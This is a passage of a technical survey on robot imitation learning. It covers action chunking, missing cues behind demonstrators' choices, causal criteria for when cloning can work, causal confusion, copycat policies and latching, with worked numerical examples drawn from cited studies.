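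Cao and Xie instead divide the actions into bins, as token-based policies do. Log loss then works again because the choices are discrete, and the rounding error grows only polynomially with $H$ if the system is stable and the policy is smooth. Smooth here means that nearby states produce overlapping distributions of actions. A deterministic policy can still have exponential error even if its output changes gradually. Fixed bins are safer than learned codes, which can have small rounding errors on the demonstrations and still violate the smoothness condition.

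Measurements on robots fit the stability account only in part. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) injected small action errors and tracked them while the robot either replayed the rest of a chunk or predicted a new one. Neither method consistently reduced the errors. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the settings of the low-level controller multiply the policy's errors. Soft, heavily damped control gives the tightest bound on failures, and stiff, lightly damped control gives the loosest. A policy with a lower loss on held-out demonstrations can therefore perform worse if it runs through a stiffer controller.

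*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* attributes chunking's reduction in compounding error to its use of older observations. A policy that picks each action from an observation several steps old has the same worst-case bound as one that executes chunks, because less error had accumulated at the time of the observation. On Libero-90, success rose from 68.9% for single actions based on the latest observation to 89.2% with chunks and 94.0% with a fixed delay. On Tool Hang, a harder assembly task, chunks raised success from 28.0% to 75.2%, but a fixed delay raised it only to 51.6%, so delay does not explain all of chunking's benefit. Choosing a random delay at each step brought Tool Hang success to 71.8%, which the researchers attribute to combining many slightly different predictors.

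Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that executing actions in chunks helps mainly by letting policies with short memories copy demonstrators who use longer ones, rather than by reducing compounding error. They trained the same kind of policy on programmed demonstrators with and without memory, in four simulated tasks. When the demonstrator had no memory, success generally fell as the robot executed more actions between observations. In a furniture-assembly task, extra training on corrections, intended to reduce compounding error, had a much smaller effect than changing the demonstrator's memory. Policies with a long enough history no longer benefited from executing long chunks.

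Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer chunks helped greatly on Tool Hang with a memoryless demonstrator and full information about the state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a small training set may have inflated the compounding error in that experiment. Zhang and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, while Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 per task, which is consistent with this explanation. More data reduces errors from imperfect fitting, but it does not give a policy a memory. Compounding error might therefore matter more than memory in small datasets and less in large ones, although nobody has yet varied both in a single experiment.

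### The demonstrator's policy has to be within reach

The elimination argument worked only because the demonstrator's policy was among the candidates. This condition is called *realisability*. It holds when some policy in the learner's class, using the learner's input $x$, equals the demonstrator's policy at every moment of the task. The log-loss result and the analysis of chunking both assume it. Ross and Bagnell's inequality holds without it, but is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small, and more data may not make $\varepsilon$ small without realisability. Simchowitz and colleagues' examples show that realisability alone is not enough when actions are continuous.

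Realisability requires a flexible enough model. It also requires an input that preserves what determined the demonstrator's action, as set out in the first section. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* explains that a powerful model is sufficient when the learner and the demonstrator have the same information about the state.

The guarantee can fail at a pause even when fitting succeeds completely. In one Libero-90 task, the demonstrator reaches a drawer handle, stops for several steps and then pulls. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* reports that a memoryless policy predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as a delayed policy except around this pause, where the memoryless policy's error was much higher.

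Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps and the image does not change during it. Of the eleven decisions made from that image, ten are to wait and one is to pull, so a memoryless policy that minimises the log loss will pull with probability 1/11 at each step. In 9% of attempts it pulls without waiting, in 6% it is still waiting after 30 steps, and in only 3.5% does it wait exactly ten steps. The policy equals $p(a \mid x)$, the best possible fit for its input, yet it rarely reproduces the demonstrator's trajectory. The product formula for $p_\pi(\tau)$ does not describe the demonstrations, because the demonstrator's choice depends on the time already spent waiting as well as on $x$.

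The loss does not reveal this problem, because a demonstrator who really did decide at random with those probabilities would produce the same minimum loss. In this case, a longer history would restore realisability.

The same paper on unobserved contexts notes that standard simulated benchmarks let the learner observe the full state, so plain cloning can match the demonstrator. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that cloning will work with human demonstrations, because people remember what they have just done and choose where to look.

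### Copying an imperfect teacher

The reward-free bound compares the clone only with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator drops one cup in ten, a perfect clone does too. Discarding the failed recordings to avoid this can interfere with realisability. Zeng and colleagues suggest that keeping only an unreliable demonstrator's successes can make the remaining actions depend on more than the current state, even if the demonstrator had no memory.

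In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey try to recover what the teacher meant to do. They model each demonstrated action as $a = a^* + \epsilon$, where $a^*$ is the intended action and $\epsilon$ is an error from an unknown distribution that can vary with the state. Ordinary cloning treats $a$ as if it were $a^*$. Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one as one the teacher might have intended. It then trains a policy to be as decisive as possible at each state while staying within these sets of possible actions. If most demonstrations in a region hit an air-hockey puck and a few narrowly miss it, the method can treat the misses as attempted hits.

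The radius $\Delta$ sets how freely the method reinterprets the data. A larger radius produces a simpler policy that may stray further from what people did, so Sagheb and Losey recommend a small radius for experts and a larger one for beginners. They compared Counter-BC with other methods that learn from fixed datasets, using artificial noise and demonstrations from 20 people. Counter-BC generally learned more effective policies in these tests, which included air hockey on a real robot arm. They recommend it for data that nobody can collect again, for continuous actions with few dimensions, and for teachers who are all trying to show the same task.

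Counter-BC gives up the guarantee of matching the demonstrator for a chance of doing better. This is worthwhile when errors scatter around the intended action. If every teacher overshoots the target by the same amount, the overshoot is already simple and consistent, and nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. Counter-BC can also remove variation that was deliberate. A teacher may move slightly left or right in response to something the robot cannot observe, and pushing the policy towards one decisive action can then remove a distinction that the task required.

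## When the human acts on something the robot cannot observe

Variation in the operator's actions that looks like noise given the robot's inputs can be a response to a cue $z$ that those inputs do not contain. In the block task, $z$ is the side the block is on, which the operator knows but the robot's opening image does not show. The effect of such a cue on the cloned policy follows directly from the loss.

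### Averaging over the missing cue

With enough data, the fitted policy becomes $p(a \mid o_R)$. Sorting the moments with robot input $o_R$ by the value of $z$ gives

$$\pi_R(a \mid o_R) = \sum_z p(a, z \mid o_R) = \sum_z p(z \mid o_R)\,\pi_H(a \mid z, o_R).$$

For each input, the clone's policy is the human's policy averaged over the cue the robot cannot observe, with each value of the cue weighted by how often it accompanied that input in the demonstrations. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the same result for a student that copies a better-informed teacher, and call it *policy averaging*.

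Suppose the block was on the left in 70% of the demonstrations and the operator always used the nearer hand. When the clone receives the opening image, it gives the left hand a probability of 0.7. If it samples, it picks the right hand for the job with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Always using the more probable hand raises this to 70%, and leaning over to look first would raise it to 100%. The weights come from the demonstrations, so the clone does worse still if the block is usually on the other side when the robot is working:

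| Behaviour at the opening image | Correct hand, block on the left 70% of the time | Correct hand, block on the left 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the clone | 58% | 42% |
| Always use the hand the clone favours | 70% | 30% |
| Look, then choose | 100% | 100% |

The clone cannot learn the strategy in the last row because it averages the operator's policies, and the operator never leaned over before choosing. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Going from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 4.6 percentage points to about 0.5, but the estimate still converges to 0.7. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that the policies the Maniformer team trained without a demonstrated look chose the correct arm only about half the time.

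When a cue is rare, it is harder to notice that the robot is missing it. Suppose that, among moments that look alike on camera, a driver hears a horn and brakes in 1%. A clone that samples its actions will brake in 1% of those moments whether or not there is a horn, so it fails to brake for 99% of the horns. A clone that takes the most probable action never brakes. But the missing sound adds only 0.056 to the average log loss at those moments, compared with 0.61 for the missing block.

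### When the mismatch does no harm

The averaging is harmless if every term in the sum is the same. The human's representation must add nothing to the prediction of the action once the robot's input is known:

$$a_H \perp \phi_H(o_H) \mid o_R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p(a \mid o_R, \phi_H(o_H)) = p(a \mid o_R).$$

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state this condition for teachers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) using information that their students lack. A policy that uses only $o_R$ can match the teacher exactly if and only if the condition holds.

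The amount by which the condition fails also has a size. The lowest log loss that any policy can reach with the robot's input exceeds the lowest loss with the human's representation added by

$$I(a; \phi_H \mid o_R) = H(a \mid o_R) - H(a \mid o_R, \phi_H),$$

the *conditional mutual information* between the action and the human's representation. It is zero exactly when the condition holds. In the block task the side determines the hand, so the second entropy is zero and the whole 0.61 is due to the missing cue.

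This requirement is much weaker than seeing the task as the human does, because the robot doesn't need information that the human notices but never acts on. The robot may also get the same information from a different source. For example, someone guiding a robot's arm by hand may judge how full a jug is from its weight, while the robot can read the load from its motor currents. The robot's past observations can also provide the information, if the policy receives them. In its bound on the performance lost, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats a hidden variable that the history fully reveals as if there were no hidden variable.

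The condition applies to one demonstrator doing one task. For example, a robot that cannot detect colour could not copy a driver who gives way to yellow taxis.

### Free choices look the same as hidden cues

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why a dataset may contain several distinct actions for the same observation: demonstrators have different styles, several choices are equally good, or the choice depends on something missing from the observation. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, picking a side at random works. But if a cyclist whom only the operator can see is approaching on one side, a policy that picks at random will hit the cyclist half the time.

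Both datasets can contain the same images with the same even split between left and right. A diffusion, flow or token policy will then fit both equally well and behave identically after training. None of these policies can reliably pick the side that the cue indicated.

ACT's style variable has the same limit. Datres and colleagues prove that for a policy to reproduce $K$ equally likely alternatives without error, a variable of this kind must carry at least $\log K$ units of information about the action beyond what the observation provides. That information comes from the recorded action, which is missing when the robot runs. The robot instead uses a fixed value or a random draw, which is unrelated to the cyclist.

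Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence beyond the input-action pairs, and later frames sometimes provide it. If the block comes into view after the arm has started moving, one can check whether the choice of arm matches the side where the block appears. Near-perfect agreement means that the operator knew where the block was. A lack of agreement is less informative, since the operator may have used a cue that was never recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approaches the problem through rewards and quantifies how much unobserved information would be needed to make all the behaviour in a dataset optimal under a single reward.

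Standard benchmarks are of little use for studying either case. Datres and colleagues found that the usual simulated robot datasets contain few observations paired with several distinct actions, and that policies predicting a single action remained competitive on them. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' comparison of flow policies with squared-error ones.

### The lighthouse example

The block clone makes only one decision. In a task with many decisions, the same averaging can produce aimless movement, as Weihs and colleagues show with a small artificial world. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher is a program that is given the goal's location and walks straight there. The student sees only $i$ squares to either side of itself, although it remembers everything it has seen and done.

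Weihs and colleagues train the student on the teacher's actions in states drawn uniformly from all possible states. Until the student has seen an end, half of the states that match its observations have the goal on the left and half have it on the right, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability. It wanders at random until an end comes into view, and only then heads for the goal. A sensible student would instead pick an end, walk until that end comes into view, and turn round if the goal is not there.

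With $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, the teacher needs 10 steps. The sensible student needs 9 steps to bring an end into view, then 1 more if the goal is there or 19 if it is not, for an average of 19. A random walk takes $9^2 = 81$ steps on average to get equally close to an end, and the clone then needs another 10 on average, for a total of 91. Of the 81 steps it takes beyond the teacher's 10, 9 come from not knowing where the goal is and 72 from copying a teacher who never had to search.

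Weihs and colleagues introduced the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns. Later work also uses it for the resulting loss in performance. Weihs and colleagues measured this loss in a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse world, training 25 students for each combination of the student's and teacher's ranges of vision. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but were much slower when the teacher saw even slightly farther. However, the largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students.

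Whether the student walks randomly depends on how the teacher's actions were collected. In complete demonstrations, the teacher always keeps going in the direction it started. A student that clones these demonstrations and remembers its own steps would therefore choose a direction once and keep to it. This is faster than a random walk, but the student is treating its own arbitrary first step as evidence about the goal. A cloned gambler makes the same mistake when only the demonstrator knew which machine pays out. If the student reaches the wrong end, it is in a situation that no demonstration contains.

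Asking the expert for more labels can worsen performance. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) reports that DAgger, which has the expert label the steps the student takes, did worse than plain cloning in partially observed tasks. The expert's labels for the same student trajectory pointed towards different goals, depending on where the hidden goal was.

### Searching is never demonstrated

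When people already know something, their demonstrations do not show a robot how to find it out. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns to pick fruit from people who judge ripeness partly by touch. The robot has only a camera, so it would do better to turn a fruit it is unsure about and inspect the far side before picking it. The people had no reason to do this because they could feel whether the fruit was hard.

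Their numerical example has two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and a tiger that carries a penalty of 100 behind the other. Listening for the tiger reduces the score by 1. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is and always opens the other door, so in the demonstrations he opens each door about half the time and never listens. A clone opens a door at random and scores $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-100) = -45$ on average. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, an agent that listens first scores 9, one point less than the demonstrator (ignoring the discount on later rewards).

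When the robot lacks information the human has, its best choice is sometimes a safe action that the human never takes. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, one of four doors opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give $-2$, and their positions change in every episode. A teacher who knows the positions always opens the door worth 2. A clone of that teacher picks among the three at random and scores $-0.67$ on average, although it could score 1 every time by learning the code. In their experiment, training by imitation alone scored $-0.59$.

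In all these cases, the robot has to get the missing behaviour from something other than the demonstrations. ADVISOR, an algorithm by Weihs and colleagues, uses a reward signal where imitation fails. BIG, by Vuorio and colleagues, uses a prior assumption about how large the penalty for exploring is.

### Deciding from a causal diagram whether imitation can work

A task may not require the robot to match the human's actions. If the operator responds to a cue that doesn't affect the result, a clone that responds differently can still do as well. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give a test for this in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. It starts from a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. The diagram includes the action $X$, the robot's inputs, the hidden causes, and the outcome $Y$, which stands for the unrecorded reward.

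The test, which they call the *$\pi$-backdoor criterion*, has three steps:

1. Choose a set $Z$ of robot inputs that the action does not affect.
2. Delete every arrow that leaves $X$. Any connection that remains between $X$ and $Y$ is due to shared causes.
3. Check that $Z$ blocks every remaining path between $X$ and $Y$.

A path is blocked if it passes through a variable in $Z$, with one exception. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, that variable blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is in $Z$.

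If some set passes, the robot can copy $P(x \mid z)$ and get the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes. The demonstrator's outcomes follow

$$P(y) = \sum_{x,z} P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z),$$

while the robot's follow the same formula with $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z)$ as the last factor. Here $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means that the policy sets the action without regard to the hidden causes. Passing the test guarantees that the two factors are equal. Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse. If no set passes, no policy that one can work out from the demonstrations will match the demonstrator in every environment that fits the diagram.

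Their example of a failure uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings contain the driver's acceleration and the positions and speeds of the cars, which serve as the input. The drone films from above and cannot see the tail light of the car in front. The light affects both the driver's acceleration and how good that acceleration turns out to be, and no recorded variable blocks this path between them. In a version with two values for each variable, the right action switches when the light does, and the positions and speeds don't indicate whether the light is on. The clone therefore averages 0.5, while the driver always scores 1.

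If the light influenced the driver but did not affect the outcome, the positions and speeds would pass the test. The clone would still accelerate at different moments from the driver, violating the condition for matching actions, but it would score just as well.

In a driving example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, a driver reacts to horns that the robot cannot hear. The horns depend entirely on the cars in front, behind and to the side, so a robot with cameras covering all three can work out when the driver would have heard one. Imitation then succeeds, with a perfect score of 1. Without the side camera, every policy averages 0.5.

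The test can also show that an input should be left out. Zhang and colleagues modified the motorway example so that the recordings include the braking of a car on the left. This braking depends on the unseen tail light and on the weather, which also affects the outcome. Since the braking is a clue to the tail light, a clone will use it to predict the driver's action. But the clone's action then varies with the weather, unlike the driver's. On their measure of the difference between the clone's outcomes and the driver's, a clone with the extra input was off by 0.29 and one without it by 0.002.

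### Several decisions in a row

For a sequence of actions, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* applies the test backwards from the last action. Each action gets its own set of inputs from what the robot has observed by then. To check an action, the user redraws the diagram so that all later actions follow the robot's policy. The action passes if its inputs block the remaining paths or if it no longer influences the outcome.

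The second way of passing allows early mistakes. For example, suppose a driver moves to the correct lane for an exit after hearing a traffic report. The robot did not hear the report, so it has to guess the lane. If a road sign later gives the same information while there is still room to change lanes, the robot can choose its final lane from the sign alone, and a wrong first guess does no harm.

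This sequential version is also necessary and sufficient, and an algorithm can find suitable inputs without trying every combination. The condition differs from the sequential backdoor condition that statisticians use to estimate the effect of a series of treatments. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples that satisfy each condition but not the other.

"Not imitable" describes the worst case. The sequential paper tested cloning in 10,000 randomly generated environments for each of four diagrams. With the one diagram that rules out imitation, the clone's average reward differed from the demonstrator's by only 0.19% on average. When imitation was possible and the clone had the correct inputs, the difference was about 0.04%, which was sampling error. The examples in which a clone loses half the reward were deliberately constructed. The loss on a real task could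 fall anywhere between these results, and it cannot be determined from the diagram alone.

### The diagram has to be right

The user has to supply the diagram and cannot confirm it from the demonstrations. In the motorway example, the two versions of the diagram that lead to opposite verdicts differ only by an arrow from the tail light to the outcome. The recordings contain neither the light nor the outcome, so they look the same in both cases. Someone who forgets the arrow will get an invalid guarantee. The sequential paper acknowledges this dependence and argues that any agent acting in an environment with hidden variables needs such knowledge from somewhere.

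*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert observes from noise hidden from both the expert and the imitator, and uses the earlier part of each trajectory to filter out the noise. This works only under a different assumption, that the earlier observations are unrelated to the noise affecting the current action. The user again has to know whether this holds for the task.

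The full sequential test takes too much computation for tasks with a thousand or more steps, according to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026). The researchers replace it with a check over a short sliding window, which is valid if influences die out within a limited time and the causal structure stays the same throughout. In simulated mazes with hidden causes, cloning from the inputs this check allowed reached 89% of the expert's success rate on routes of about 300 steps. This fell to 71% at about 700 steps and 31% at over 1,000, because small errors still accumulated. Methods that ignored the causal structure almost never reached the goal. However, the researchers knew the correct causal diagram because they had added the hidden causes to the mazes themselves.

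Nobody has such a diagram for the pixels of a camera image, but drawing one by hand can still be practical for a single decision, using objects and events instead of pixels. In the block task, the side the block is on affects both which hand the operator chooses and whether that hand can reach the block easily. The opening image does not show the side, so it leaves this path open and the test fails. An image taken after the robot has leaned over shows the side, and it blocks the path if the operator also waits until then to choose.

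## When the robot relies on the wrong cue

Leaning over to look for the block gives the robot information it lacked, but extra input can also do harm. A camera image or a record of past observations may contain cues that accompany the demonstrator's actions without causing them. A clone that relies on such a cue can match the recordings closely and still fail when it acts, a problem known as *causal confusion*.

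### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second network drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on.

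Suppose the driver brakes for 50 frames when a pedestrian steps out, and the light follows the pedal one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. But a clone that follows this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the clone brakes. In the first frame of each stop, the driver brakes with the light off, but such frames are so rare that fitting them barely lowers the loss.

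Held-out demonstrations do not expose the error, because a human is still braking in them and the light still comes on when there is a pedestrian. Once the clone drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer tracks whether there is a pedestrian, even though a good driver would still brake for one.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks (MountainCar and a one-legged Hopper) and three Atari games, using trained programs as demonstrators. Some clones received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The others received random noise instead or, in the games, the original images. All of the clones predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the data grew, the scores of clones without the extra input approached the demonstrator's, while clones with it needed many more demonstrations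 or never caught up. In Pong, the clone with the extra input had a lower held-out loss than the clone without it, but also a lower score.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one driving policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
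| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history had lower prediction error on held-out data than the policy without it, but it drove worse. Ordinary overfitting therefore can't explain the worse driving, although the experiment does not show which part of the history the policy wrongly relied on.

### Finding the real causes by intervention

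Recorded demonstrations may not be enough to distinguish the variables that cause the demonstrator's action from those that are only correlated with it. In MountainCar, the two variables that determined the action had mutual information of 0.38 and 0.71 bits with it, and the previous action, which had been added as an extra variable, had 0.65 bits. A standard statistical test checks whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. Under that condition, the values for all three variables fell below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine them, so the test would identify none of them as a cause.

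De Haan and colleagues propose intervening to find which inputs the robot should use. They first train one network to act from any subset of its inputs by blanking out a random subset at each training step. The robot then tries out different subsets, and a linear regression on the total reward of each attempt estimates how much each input helps. The regression makes the search practical, since even 30 inputs have about a billion subsets.

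On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. On the games, a separate network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally each describe one thing, such as the position of the ball. On Pong and UpNDown, the method then matched clones trained without the misleading number, and on Enduro it improved results. When the researchers deliberately mixed the MountainCar variables, the score fell from −137 to −145.

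This version needs a reward for each attempt, which cloning was meant to avoid. An alternative is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states where the subsets disagree most, and keep the inputs that best predict the answers. This method needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which required hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. The method did not work on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for the score.

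### Copying the previous action

A brake light can be covered, but a policy's history often can't be removed because the policy needs it. For example, it takes two images to show how fast the car in front is moving. The same images also show how the robot itself has just moved, and therefore roughly what its last action was.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use the term *copycat problem* for a policy that learns to repeat the demonstrator's previous action. The problem arises when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the observation history reveals the previous one. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. In a 200-frame recording, the driver switches from brake to accelerator once. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only in that frame, so its open-loop error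 is about 0.5%, but in the car it would never pull away.

One study compared how predictable the actions of clones and demonstrators were in six simulated movement tasks. The clones received joint positions from the last two frames but no velocities. For each task, the researchers trained a separate network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators' in every task. On Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. Clones tended to perform worst in the tasks where this difference was largest. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move, and a two-legged walker fell because it kept one knee extended.

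The previous action often resembles the correct next one, so removing all information about it from the policy's internal features would also remove information that helps predict the next action. Wen and colleagues therefore train an opponent network to guess the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's features $e_t$ and the correct next action $a_t$. They train the policy to predict $a_t$ while making the opponent fail, which raises the entropy $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$. Because the opponent already has $a_t$, discarding information that the two actions share would not make its guesses worse. A second penalty limits the total information in the features.

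These are the average rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

History helped in five of the six tasks even without the remedy, because the clones needed the velocities it provided, but it also led them to rely on the wrong cue. On Hopper, adding the opponent network without the second penalty raised the open-loop error on held-out actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095 but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. Choosing the policy with the lower open-loop error would therefore have meant choosing the one that performed worse.

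The remedy requires the engineer to know which misleading cue to remove. Wen and colleagues also report that it has not yet significantly improved policies that work from images.

### Latching onto a random first choice

A policy that conditions on its history can also treat its own past actions as if they were the demonstrator's. The lighthouse student did this when it used its arbitrary first step as evidence about the goal.

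*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, by Swamy and colleagues, shows this with a gambling problem that Ortega and colleagues posed in 2021. There are five arms, and one, chosen at random, is correct for the whole episode. The demonstrator knows which arm is correct and pulls it 90% of the time, and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Each pull produces a signal, which is positive for the correct arm and negative for the rest, but is flipped 30% of the time. The clone receives the pulls and signals so far and has to choose the next pull.

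At the start, the clone has no information and picks an arm at random, say arm 1. The signal is negative. In the demonstrations, arm 1 followed by a negative signal usually meant that arm 1 was correct and the signal was flipped, since the demonstrator rarely pulled a wrong arm. A clone that has fitted the demonstrations perfectly therefore acts as if the probability that arm 1 is correct were

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.025 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79.$$

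But the clone's pull was random, so it contains no information about the correct arm. Only the signal does:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 4 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.3}{3.1} \approx 0.10.$$

The clone pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.72, but the correct probability is 0.11. If the second signal is also negative, the clone's probability rises to 0.98, while the correct one falls to 0.04. This error is called *latching*. The clone treats its own repeated pulls as evidence for arm 1, and that evidence outweighs the signals.

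Whether the clone escapes depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose it has settled on a wrong arm and behaves as the demonstrator would if that arm were correct. If the signal is flipped with probability $\epsilon$, each pull changes the log odds of the wrong arm against the correct one by an average of

$$(0.9 - 0.025)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.025} \;-\; (0.9 + 0.025)(1 - 2\epsilon)\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

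The left-hand term is the false evidence from the clone's own pulls, and the right-hand term is the evidence from the signals. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the total is about 2.8, so the error grows quickly. The total becomes negative only when fewer than about 2.7% of the signals are flipped. With a demonstrator who is right half the time, this limit rises to 20%, because a careless demonstrator's pulls are weaker evidence.

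A small change in either error rate can reverse the sign. Accordingly, Swamy and colleagues found sharp *phase transitions* between success and failure. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination of error rates. The clone matched the demonstrator for some combinations, but for others it kept pulling its first arm and was right in only a fifth of the episodes. A learner that discounted its own pulls matched the demonstrator everywhere except at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the signals contain no information. They computed both policies exactly from the probabilities, so imperfect training did not affect the results.

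The next experiments used two simulated running tasks in which the demonstrator knew the target speed. In one, a cheetah received only a signal showing whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In the other, the target for a four-legged ant became visible after 200 steps. Clones given the last five time steps performed worse on average than clones given only the current one. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply when it received the same history.

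Their theory attributes the difference to early mistakes. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode, and in some problems a clone's first errors continue to hurt its performance. For interactive methods such as DAgger, the long-run average loss depends only on the error that remains after the learner has had time to work out the hidden fact, provided it can recover from its early mistakes. The hidden fact must also show up in the learner's observations. In the gambling problem every pull produces a signal, whereas the fruit-picking robot of the previous section learns about the far side of a fruit only if it turns the fruit over. That may be why DAgger helps here but did worse than cloning in that section's search tasks.

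### Remedies and what they assume

Swamy and colleagues argue that a learner must interact with the environment to be sure of avoiding latching, so methods that use only recordings, such as Wen and colleagues' opponent network, cannot offer a general guarantee. Later methods for recorded data overcome this limitation by assuming more about the task.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the fact that whoever collects demonstrations can usually choose how each one starts. If the starting states are random, nothing that happened earlier can link them to a misleading cue such as a brake light. The method keeps an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically related to both that input and the demonstrator's actions shortly afterwards. It needs no reward and no further answers from the demonstrator.

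With enough demonstrations, the method provably never discards an input that the demonstrator used. The proof assumes that the causal structure stays the same over time, that the demonstrator responds only to information about the underlying state, within a known number of steps, and that the probabilities vary smoothly. The method also needs a measurement of the starting state, and inputs that separate the misleading cue from everything else. The researchers tested it on images of a balancing pole and a two-jointed arm, each with a mark in the corner that showed the previous action. It performed nearly as well as covering the mark by hand for the pole, but fell further short for the arm, probably because the image compression had not separated the mark cleanly.

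Self-driving research has a related problem called *inertia*, in which a car stops at a light and stays there. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps only the two whose past values improve a prediction of the car's speed. In a driving simulator, the method reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. It identifies true causes only if the variables include everything that influences the speed. If something is missing, a misleading variable can improve the prediction just as well as a real cause.

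Shao and colleagues tested their method for filtering out hidden disturbances on airline pricing, where experts set prices according to seasonal demand, and fluctuating operating costs then shift the prices. They write the recorded action as $a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $u_t$ is what only the expert knows and $\varepsilon_t$ is the disturbance. Past prices are clues to both, so ordinary cloning from the history $h_t$ learns part of the disturbance as if it were the expert's intention. The method assumes that disturbances $k$ or more steps apart are unrelated, and looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

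$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

In the pricing simulation, ordinary cloning, with or without history, scored close to a random policy, and the new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as $k$ grew. At $k = 20$ it did about as well as a method that ignores the expert's private knowledge, because a history that ends 20 steps ago reveals little about current demand. The new method also requires the disturbance to be additive and the user to supply $k$ or an upper limit on it.

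### History in newer robot policies

Diffusion policies that predict chunks of actions seem less prone to copying their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measured how well past actions predict the next one, much as Wen and colleagues had. In three simulated tasks, the policies' actions depended less on their past actions than the demonstrators' did, the reverse of the copycat problem. The paper proposes training policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, nearly the opposite of hiding the previous action.

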